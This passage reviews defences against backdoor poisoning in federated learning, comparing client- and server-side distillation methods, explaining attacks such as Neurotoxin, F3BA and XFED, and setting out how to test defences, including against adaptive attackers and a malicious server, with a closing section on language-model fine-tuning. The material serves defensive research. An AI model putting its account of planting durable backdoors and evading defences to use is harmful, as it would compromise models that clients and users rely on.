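Training on clean labels can stop the build-up if it removes some of the backdoor independently of the teacher. If it halves what distillation leaves each round, the backdoor's strength settles at about 0.05. SPFL's low attack success suggests that something similar happened in its experiments, but a client with few examples may not be able to remove as much. A teacher that never learns from the global model avoids the build-up altogether, because each round's cleaning uses an uncontaminated reference.

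The distillation weight rises linearly, so the defence is weakest in the early rounds. Low early weights stop a poorly trained teacher from holding the student back, but they also let more of the backdoor through, and some of it can then pass into later teachers. The defence is strongest late in training because the teacher is the more trusted model. When the suspect global model is the teacher, a rising weight instead does the most damage late in training.

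SPFL also assumes the client has a recent local model. A client taking part for the first time has none, and one that rarely takes part has a teacher many rounds out of date. If the global model was already backdoored when the client joined, the client's first local model may be contaminated too.

### Fed-NAD: a teacher trained only on the client's data

Fed-NAD removes the link between the teacher and the global model. Each honest client keeps a separate teacher, which it trains only on its own data with ordinary cross-entropy. The client then trains the received model using the true labels and the attention-map loss for three groups of layers. The teacher keeps learning across rounds, but the client never shares it or trains it on the received model's outputs.

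Ma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 without a central server. Ten clients, two of them malicious, sent their models to one another, and each client averaged the models for itself. In the data-poisoning attack, the malicious clients added triggers to 20% of their pictures and changed those pictures' labels to the attacker's target class. The model-poisoning attack was Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that training by honest clients rarely changes. The table gives attack success in per cent. Norm clipping shrinks any update that exceeds a set length.

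| Attack and data | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Norm clipping | Fed-NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, evenly spread data | 99.7 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 24.0 |
| Data poisoning, δ = 0.25 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 77.1 | 74.0 |
| Model poisoning, evenly spread data | 99.7 | 100.0 | 71.8 | 27.1 |
| Model poisoning, δ = 0.25 | 97.9 | 78.0 | 75.2 | 58.2 |

Fed-NAD removed most of the backdoor when the clients had similar data. On heterogeneous data, it left attack success at 58–74%, and under data poisoning it was only three points better than norm clipping. The abstract reports reductions of 30% to 60%, but on heterogeneous data with data poisoning, attack success was about 24 points lower than with plain averaging.

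The likely reason is that a teacher trained on heterogeneous data learns features that suit only part of the task. In the MOON experiments, clients that trained alone scored 20 points below FedAvg. Clients in the Fed-NAD experiments averaged about 5,000 images each, far more than many real clients would have.

Matching such a teacher could also damage the student's knowledge of missing classes. A teacher trained without pictures of ships has not been trained to respond to the shapes that distinguish them, and matching its attention on cat pictures may weaken those responses in the student. Fed-NAD's accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 0.3 points on heterogeneous data, but this test may not reveal the loss. Accuracy with plain averaging was about 97% on heterogeneous data and 89–90% on evenly spread data. Since heterogeneity normally lowers accuracy, the researchers probably tested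 each client on data like its own, where forgetting a missing class would not reduce accuracy.

### BDPFL: two models that learn from each other

BDPFL (Backdoor Defense for Personalized Federated Learning) lets the teacher learn from the global model without copying its weights. Each client trains two models. One starts as a copy of the global model, and the client returns it to the server after training. The other is a personal model that the client keeps between rounds. The two models learn from each other on every batch, so each is both teacher and student.

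The models match their outputs and also their heatmaps, which Zhu and colleagues compute with a method called Grad-CAM. An ordinary attention map adds up all the channels in a layer. Grad-CAM first weights each channel by how strongly it affects the score of a particular class, so the heatmap shows which regions support the prediction "cat", for example. Let p be the output of the global copy, v the output of the personal model, and Hₗ the heatmap of a model at layer l. The two losses are

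L_copy = CE(y, p) + λ · KL(v(τ) ‖ p(τ)) + Σₗ ‖Hₗ(copy) − Hₗ(personal)‖²

L_personal = CE(y, v) + λ · KL(p(τ) ‖ v(τ)) + Σₗ βₗ ‖Hₗ(personal) − Hₗ(copy)‖²

with layer weights

βₗ = 1/(1 + γl)

The weights fall with depth because Zhu and colleagues expect backdoors to pass mainly through the deeper layers. For the first four layers, the weights are 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20 with γ = 1, and 0.09, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 with γ = 10. Raising γ from 1 to 10 mostly weakens the loss as a whole, because it divides these weights by between 5.5 and 8.2 but increases the ratio of the first to the fourth only from 2.5 to 3.7. Zhu and colleagues found γ = 1 sufficient.

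BDPFL's written explanation and published equation put these weights in different places, so anyone implementing it has to choose between them. The text applies the weights to what the personal model learns from the global copy, as in the losses above. The equation puts them in the global copy's loss instead, so the personal model would match the suspect global copy's heatmaps at full strength in every layer. The text's version makes more sense for a defence, since the personal model is the one the client trusts.

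The main experiments divided the data among 100 clients at δ = 0.5. Ten clients took part in each round, three of which were always malicious. In a distributed backdoor attack, each attacker trains on a different piece of the trigger, and the complete trigger activates the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, BDPFL lowered this attack's success rate from 81.58% to 2.45% and raised accuracy on clean pictures from 72.87% to 80.71%.

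Heatmaps contributed much of the improvement. When Zhu and colleagues matched the raw outputs of the middle layers instead, attack success was 14.73% and accuracy was 71.14%, slightly lower than without a defence. With the full method, attack success stayed below 10% as they varied δ from 0.05 to 10, although the attack also became less effective without a defence as the data grew more heterogeneous.

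These attacks were fairly easy to stop without BDPFL. Multi-Krum alone lowered the success rate of the distributed attack to 5.92%, with an accuracy of 74.44%. With BDPFL, the success rate was 3.5 points lower and accuracy was 6.3 points higher. PFedBA, an attack designed for personalised federated learning, was a harder test. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% without a defence and 6.23% with BDPFL.

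BDPFL's scores on heterogeneous data look much better than Fed-NAD's, but the experiments differed too much for a direct comparison. An honest BDPFL client took part in about 72 of the 1,000 rounds and made 20 passes over its data each time. That is roughly 1,400 passes in all, compared with 100 for a Fed-NAD client. Longer training gives the personal model more time to learn and the client more chances to clean the global copy.

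It is also unclear which of BDPFL's two models the scores describe. The server averages all updates without filtering, so three attackers add to the backdoor in every round. A personal model could plausibly resist the backdoor, which can reach it only through distillation. An attack success rate of 2.45% in the global model would be much more surprising, and much more valuable to clients that join late.

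### Fed-CBE: forgetting before distillation

Li, Shen and colleagues, in *Fed-CBE*, propose damaging the backdoor first and using distillation to repair the model afterwards. Their defence has three parts:

- The client periodically resets layers in alternation, which disrupts the deeper parameters and prevents a backdoor from building up over many rounds.
- It trains the model to spread probability evenly over the wrong classes, a step that needs no knowledge of the trigger.
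- It distils knowledge from its own past local models to restore accuracy on the main task.

The second part maximises entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Suppose the model is given a picture of a cat and, with "cat" excluded, assigns 0.88 to "dog" and 0.12 to "ship". Training moves both towards 0.50. If a backdoor makes the model favour the attacker's class, this weakens the preference, and the client doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose.

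The same step flattens the ranking of the wrong classes, which FedNTD preserves to prevent forgetting. The past local models then have to restore that ranking, but they can only do so if they learned it from an earlier global model, and they may have learned the backdoor from that model too.

Resetting layers could also interfere with averaging, which works badly when models start from different random values, so honest clients would probably need to reset the same layers at the same time to the same values.

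Li and colleagues tested the defence on three datasets and three network architectures. They report near-zero attack success in most settings, and very low success even with a high share of malicious clients. Resetting could give the defence an advantage over SPFL when a backdoor accumulates slowly, because it does not need a perfectly clean teacher. But a contaminated teacher could still reintroduce the backdoor during the repair, so the age and source of the saved models matter.

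### Storage, computation and small datasets

All four defences require the client to keep at least one model between rounds, whereas in FedAvg the client can delete its model after sending its update. A ResNet18, with about 11 million parameters, takes up about 45 megabytes at standard precision. That is little for a hospital server but may be a burden on a small device. The last column of the table is based on how each defence works, not on experiments with small clients.

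| Defence | What the client keeps | What a client with little data loses |
|---|---|---|
| SPFL | Its last local model | The clean training needed to stop a backdoor building up in the teacher |
| Fed-NAD | A teacher trained only on its own data | Much of the protection, because the teacher is weak, and possibly knowledge of missing classes |
| BDPFL | A personal model | Independence, because the personal model has to learn more from the suspect copy |
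| Fed-CBE | Past local models | Accuracy after each reset, because it has few examples with which to repair the layers |

The defences also need more computation. If a gradient computation takes as long as two forward passes, SPFL and BDPFL roughly double the computation for an ordinary batch because they train two models. BDPFL needs still more because each Grad-CAM heatmap requires another gradient. Fed-NAD needs about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training because it trains the teacher first and then runs it again during distillation.

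A client with little data could save an early copy of the global model, from when it believes training was still clean, and use it as the teacher. The copy would have learned from everyone's data, and later poisoned updates would not affect it. But the client needs some reason to believe that the early model was clean, and the copy becomes less useful as a teacher as the global model improves.

### Distillation at the server

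A server can draw on a much broader set of teachers, because it receives models trained on every participating client's data. FedDF, an early method, trains the global model to match the combined predictions of the client models on unlabelled public data. FedRAD gives more weight to client models whose predictions are often the median. Both methods limit one client's influence on the global model's outputs, but Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* that they can still pass a backdoor on to the global model because they do not exclude compromised teachers.

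Attackers have also designed backdoors with these defences in mind. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) introduced F3BA, which flips the signs of about 1% of the model's weights, choosing those that matter least for normal accuracy. It also adjusts the trigger to produce the strongest response in the altered network. The changes are small and later training barely disturbs them, so the backdoor is harder to detect and erase.

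Alharbi and colleagues tested distillation without filtering by removing parts of their defence, RKD. In the full method, the server groups client models by their similarity to the current global model, keeps the most similar group and selects the models closest to that group's median. It then distils the selected models' average output into the new global model, using unlabelled data equal to 16% of the training set. Without the filtering steps, distillation worked reasonably well when 20% of clients used a distributed backdoor attack, but much less well at 40%. It failed badly when 60% used the F3BA attack.

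With the filters but no distillation, attack success stayed low, but accuracy fell by about 20% compared with the full method. So in RKD, filtering provides most of the security, while distillation combines the selected models into an accurate one. The full method kept attack success below 17% and accuracy above 80%. However, its filter depends on the global model being sound, because once that model has an established backdoor, malicious models may be the ones that resemble it most.

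In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) found a case in which distillation itself removed the backdoor. Their server clusters the updates, excludes clients that repeatedly look suspicious, and trains a clean copy of the global model to match the remaining clients' average output. This training uses artificial images from a generator, which needs a small set of clean pictures. The hardest attack on CIFAR-10 used very few poisoned examples, and its success rate was 91.3% with clustering and exclusion alone. Adding distillation lowered this to 1.3%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 87.5% to 76.1%.

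That success depended on the clients having similar data. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was already 80.6% at δ = 100, where the split is still close to even. It was 93.0% at δ = 10 and 88.7% at δ = 1. The defence worked much better on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with attack success of 1.75% at δ = 100 and 16.5% at δ = 1. Syros and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety within CIFAR-10's classes, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

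*MULTIKD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses every client model as a teacher without filtering any. It defends networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. The server uses a small set of clean, labelled graphs to train the global model to match the teachers' attention maps and the similarities between the maps of different layers. Across four datasets and four attacks, attack success was 24–99% without a defence and at most 8.6% with MULTIKD. As in SPFL, the student learns from the teachers' internal responses to clean data, which may explain why the method works better than distilling the outputs of unfiltered client models. But the tests used different data and attacks from RKD's, so they don't show that filtering is unnecessary for images.

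These three server defences need access to the individual client models, so they are hard to combine with secure aggregation. This cryptographic method reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so that the server cannot infer a client's private data from its model. With secure aggregation, the honest clients have to remove backdoors themselves.

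## Testing a defence before relying on it

Anyone planning to use a client-side defence should first test it in a simulation of their own system, because the published experiments leave out important comparisons. Park and colleagues, for example, never ran FedDefender without attackers or gave ordinary clients the same amount of training. The procedure below tests whether a defence beats simpler methods under attack, and whether that is because it resists the attack or just because it trains better.

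### The runs to make

1. Match the simulation to the real system in the number of clients, the share picked per round, the model and the amount of local training. Set aside a test set that covers every class.
2. Choose four training methods: FedAvg, plain distillation from the global model, a regularisation method such as FedProx, and the defence. Tune each of them on runs without an attack, since a real operator won't know which attack to tune for.
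3. Run every method with and without an attack.
4. Give every method the same number of gradient steps. To match FedDefender's two weight changes and three gradients per batch, run ordinary clients with two passes over their data for each defended pass, and then with three.
5. Repeat everything with at least five random seeds. For each seed, use the same data split, starting weights, attackers and choice of clients for all methods.
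6. Vary the heterogeneity, the share of attackers and the server rule, one at a time.
7. Attack the defence again with an attacker who knows how it works.

With one attack and five seeds, the basic comparison takes 40 runs. Adding two more values of δ, two more server rules and two more attacker shares brings the total to 240. The new attacker shares only need runs with an attack, because the existing runs without one can be reused.

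Tests of a defence should include plain averaging as one of the server's aggregation rules. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed nine industry platforms for federated learning and found a robust aggregation rule in only two.

Heterogeneous client data matters in testing, since a defence can look strong only because the honest clients resemble one another. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and found that about half used identically distributed data. Shome and Eiers (2026) still used such data in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* to evaluate a new server defence, with 9 of 25 clients malicious.

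The survey also shows that this choice can hide a defence's weakness. With the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, and from 80% to 59% under STAT-OPT. With another common splitting method, which forms groups of clients with similar data, accuracy under the same attack was still 75% at the most uneven setting. A test report should therefore name the splitting method as well as its parameter.

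### Separating robustness from a general gain

The numbers in this table are invented. They show accuracy in per cent for ordinary FedAvg, FedAvg with as many gradient steps as the defences, and three imaginary defences. The last three columns compare each method with ordinary FedAvg.

| Method | No attack | Attack | Loss from attack | Gain under attack | General gain | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
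| FedAvg | 70 | 60 | 10 | – | – | – |
| FedAvg, equal steps | 77 | 67 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Defence A | 78 | 68 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Defence B | 71 | 68 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Defence C | 61 | 59 | 2 | −1 | −9 | 8 |

The general gain is the improvement without an attack. The robustness gain is the reduction in the loss that the attack causes. The two always add up to the gain under attack:

gain under attack = general gain + robustness gain

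Of the three defences, only B improves accuracy by resisting the attack. A is as accurate as B under attack, but it loses as much accuracy to the attack as FedAvg does, and extra training alone gives nearly the same result. A paper that reports only accuracy under attack would not show this difference. C loses the least accuracy, but it is less accurate than FedAvg both with and without the attack. A small loss is not enough to recommend a defence, because a model that always guesses loses nothing.

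The same calculation works on published results that include both conditions. HYDRA-FL's MOON version beat FedAvg by 2.7 points under attack on CIFAR-10 at δ = 0.1, but only 0.4 of those points came from robustness.

The robustness gain is noisier than a single accuracy because it combines four averages. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and the test uses n independent seeds, the standard deviation of the robustness gain is

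2s / √n

If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, as Lee and colleagues found on very heterogeneous data, five seeds give a margin of error of 2.7 points, so a true gain of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Twenty seeds would reduce the margin to 1.3 points. Using the same seeds for every method usually helps too, because some of the random variation cancels out in the comparison.

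### What to measure

Final accuracy should be an average over the last part of training, since one round can be unusually good or bad. Chen and colleagues recommend the mean and standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds, which is ten rounds in a run of 100. Best accuracy is also worth reporting, because a large gap between it and final accuracy shows that the model deteriorates or fluctuates. The standard deviation over rounds measures fluctuation within a single run, so it can't replace repeating the run with different seeds.

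Overall accuracy can also hide damage to small classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except one. Under STAT-OPT, the average of the ten per-class accuracies was only 27%. Overall accuracy was 48%, because the large class held up best and dominated the overall figure. This made the imbalanced system seem more robust than the balanced one, which had an overall accuracy of 43%.

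Accuracy also varies between clients. In the same survey's FEMNIST experiment with the trimmed mean, STAT-OPT lowered the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended below 66%. Only 4% of the 50 papers reported results per client. A simple way to measure this is to average the accuracy of the worst-off tenth of clients on their own test data. This figure complements accuracy on the test set with every class.

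To test a defence against backdoors, the tester should add triggers only to images outside the attacker's chosen class, and also measure how often a model trained without attackers predicts that class. The tester should report normal accuracy alongside the attack success rate. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, Chen and colleagues found that a distributed backdoor attack reached a high success rate at one proportion of attackers, but normal accuracy collapsed at the same proportion, so an operator would probably notice the attack.

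Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures in their benchmark:

robustness score = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − attack success rate

A perfect defence scores 2, and the best two reached about 1.75 with several local steps per round. The score is convenient for ranking, but two defences that few operators would consider equally good can both score 1.75: one keeps 95% of its accuracy but lets 20% of triggers work, and the other keeps 75% and stops every trigger.

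### Realistic numbers of attackers

In most papers' experiments, about 20% of clients are malicious. In a system of a million phones, that means 200,000 compromised devices. Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% realistic, with the server picking clients at random. Some experiments instead guarantee that attackers take part in every round, which Fang and Chen also call unrealistic.

Random client selection makes a large difference because some rounds contain no attacker, and honest clients can use those rounds to repair the model. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, about 10% of rounds contain no attacker when 20 clients are malicious, and 58% when five are. Chen and colleagues calculate that an adversary would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of at least four attackers in a round.

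The experiments used plain averaging and tested only backdoors. Under realistic conditions, the attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, but several still had high success rates on image and text data.

Khan and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on a language dataset from Stack Overflow, with about 342,000 users as clients and 50 taking part per round. The STAT-OPT attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were attackers but had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 5% were. Khan and colleagues note that *Back to the Drawing Board*, an earlier study of production systems, measured some damage on other datasets with only 0.01% attackers, so this threshold doesn't apply everywhere.

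*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) concluded that simple, computationally light defences make federated learning highly robust under practical conditions. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) disagree in *XFED*, arguing that malware could infect many phones and poison each one's update without any communication between them, which removes one practical obstacle to a large attack. On MNIST, their XFED attack defeated five server defences when only 5% of clients were attackers. This shows that attackers need not coordinate, but not that anyone could infect 5% of a large system's clients. Most of the experiments' data was also identically distributed across clients.

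The right share of compromised clients to test depends on the system. For phones, 1%, 5% and 10% are sensible values. Among ten hospitals, one compromised hospital is already 10%, and the server may pick it every round. A run with 20% is still useful for comparison with published results.

### Old and new attacks

About 40% of the defence papers in the survey used simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping. XFED shows what can happen when a defence faces an attack its designers did not test. The table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, with 20% attackers. SignGuard filters updates by the signs of their values, and FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes on a small trusted dataset.

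| Server defence | LIE | STAT-OPT | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6.9 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 7.7 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| SignGuard | 5.3 | Not tested | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 11.3 | Not tested | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | Not tested | 7.4 |

Testing SignGuard only against LIE would suggest that an attack costs it about 5 points, but XFED almost destroyed the model. FLTrust withstood every attack, but it needs the server to have representative data. On a dataset of customer purchases, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the server's trusted examples became strongly skewed towards some classes.

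An older attack can be stronger than a newer one. STAT-OPT, from 2020, did more damage to the trimmed mean than the newer XFED did. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, random noise was the most damaging untargeted attack on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy, averaged over the defences, from 71.2% to 50.3%, while LIE lowered it only to 70.1%. On MNIST, LIE did more damage than random noise, lowering accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%. A test therefore needs both simple and recent attacks, and the defence's worst result is more informative than its average.

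These benchmarks show that good results against LIE or label flipping are weak evidence about other attacks. They cover only server defences, so they don't measure how FedDefender or HYDRA-FL would perform against XFED.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the simulated attacker knows the defence's code and settings and designs its updates to do as much damage as possible despite them. This is a stricter test than running standard attacks, which may fail only because nobody designed them to beat this defence.

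Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, a server defence that predicts each client's next update and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. Against a standard attack, it caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Against an attack tailored to it, with FedAvg as the training algorithm, it missed 67% to 100% of malicious clients across four datasets. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that broke every existing backdoor defence it tested.

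An evaluation of FedDefender should focus on errors that the label check can't detect, such as probabilities swapped between wrong classes. With ten classes, a prediction has nine free values, because its ten probabilities must sum to one. The cosine rule reduces these to a single number, the teacher weight α, so the prediction can change slightly in eight independent ways without changing α. Some of these changes are harmless, but others alter what the student learns about how the classes relate.

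A second gap comes from the client's data. If the teacher's error rate on class j is Eⱼ and that class makes up a share sₖⱼ of client k's data, the client finds errors on a share

Σⱼ sₖⱼ Eⱼ

of its images. Suppose a poisoned model misclassifies 40% of ships and nothing else. On a balanced test set with ten classes, that costs 4 points of accuracy. A client with 500 images, five of them ships, would expect to see only two errors, or 0.4% of its data. The check works correctly on those two pictures, but two pictures can't do much to repair the model.

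Before running any attack, the tester can estimate this weakness by counting how many honest clients in the simulation have a useful number of examples of each class. Classes that only a few clients hold are the most exposed.

A tester can also evaluate the check separately from the rest of the defence. The tester starts the client from a clean global model but edits the teacher's predictions, for example by making them wrong on rare classes or swapping probabilities among the incorrect classes. Comparing the student's accuracy on the full test set with that of a student trained without a teacher then shows how much of the error got through. An attacker might be unable to produce exactly those errors, and a real client would start from poisoned weights, so this test complements a full adaptive attack but doesn't replace it.

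### A malicious server

FedDefender and HYDRA-FL assume an honest server. A malicious server can send each client a different model, so it could give one hospital a backdoored model and the others a clean one. Robust aggregation can't prevent this, because the server runs the aggregation. FedSSD's credibility matrix doesn't help either, since the server could falsify it.

FedDefender's label check still works against obvious errors, because it uses the client's own labels. But a client's updates may reveal which classes it lacks, and the server could target errors at those classes. Clients could compare cryptographic fingerprints of the models they received, over a channel that the server doesn't control. This would expose a server that sends different models to different clients, but not one that sends everyone the same poisoned model. A teacher trained only on the client's own data, as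 in Fed-NAD, remains outside the server's control.

Changing the training loss through distillation does not by itself guarantee that a client's data stays private. The client still sends an update computed from its own examples, and *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that reconstruct private training data from such updates.

Two common protections, differential privacy and secure aggregation, apply to the updates that clients send. With differential privacy, clients limit the size of their updates and random noise is added. This bounds what the result can reveal about any one example or client, but usually lowers accuracy. If the server is malicious, the clients have to add the noise themselves. Secure aggregation hides individual updates by revealing only their sum. A malicious server can weaken this protection by sending the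 other clients models whose updates it can predict, then subtracting those updates from the sum.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Park and colleagues tested FedDefender only on image classifiers, and Khan and colleagues did the same with HYDRA-FL, so their results are not evidence that either defence works for language models. The threat does carry over to language models, since Chen and colleagues found that several backdoors remained effective under realistic conditions on IMDB film reviews and AG News articles. The label check needs no change for these text-classification tasks, but training a model to predict the next word differs in ways that affect the defence.

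The main difference is that several next words may be reasonable, while the training text contains only one. Suppose a sound teacher gives the word in the text a probability of 0.2, another reasonable word 0.5, and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of others. The cosine rule gives this teacher a weight of only 0.37, much as it would for a mistake, so the client loses much of the benefit of distillation even without an attack.

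The temperature also needs adjusting. If a teacher gives the correct word a probability of 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the rest of a 10,000-word vocabulary, softening at FedDefender's τ = 2 reduces the correct word's probability to 0.02. Real predictions are less evenly spread, but a client would probably still have to use a temperature close to 1 or keep only the teacher's most likely words.

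Fine-tuning a language model provides a teacher that isn't available when an image classifier is trained from scratch. Clients often freeze the original model and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. A client can then switch the adapter off and use the original model as a teacher, which takes no extra storage. No participant in the federated training has changed this model, but it performs worse on the new task than the global model does. It may also contain a backdoor from its publisher or training data, so the tester should measure its attack success rate before federated training begins.
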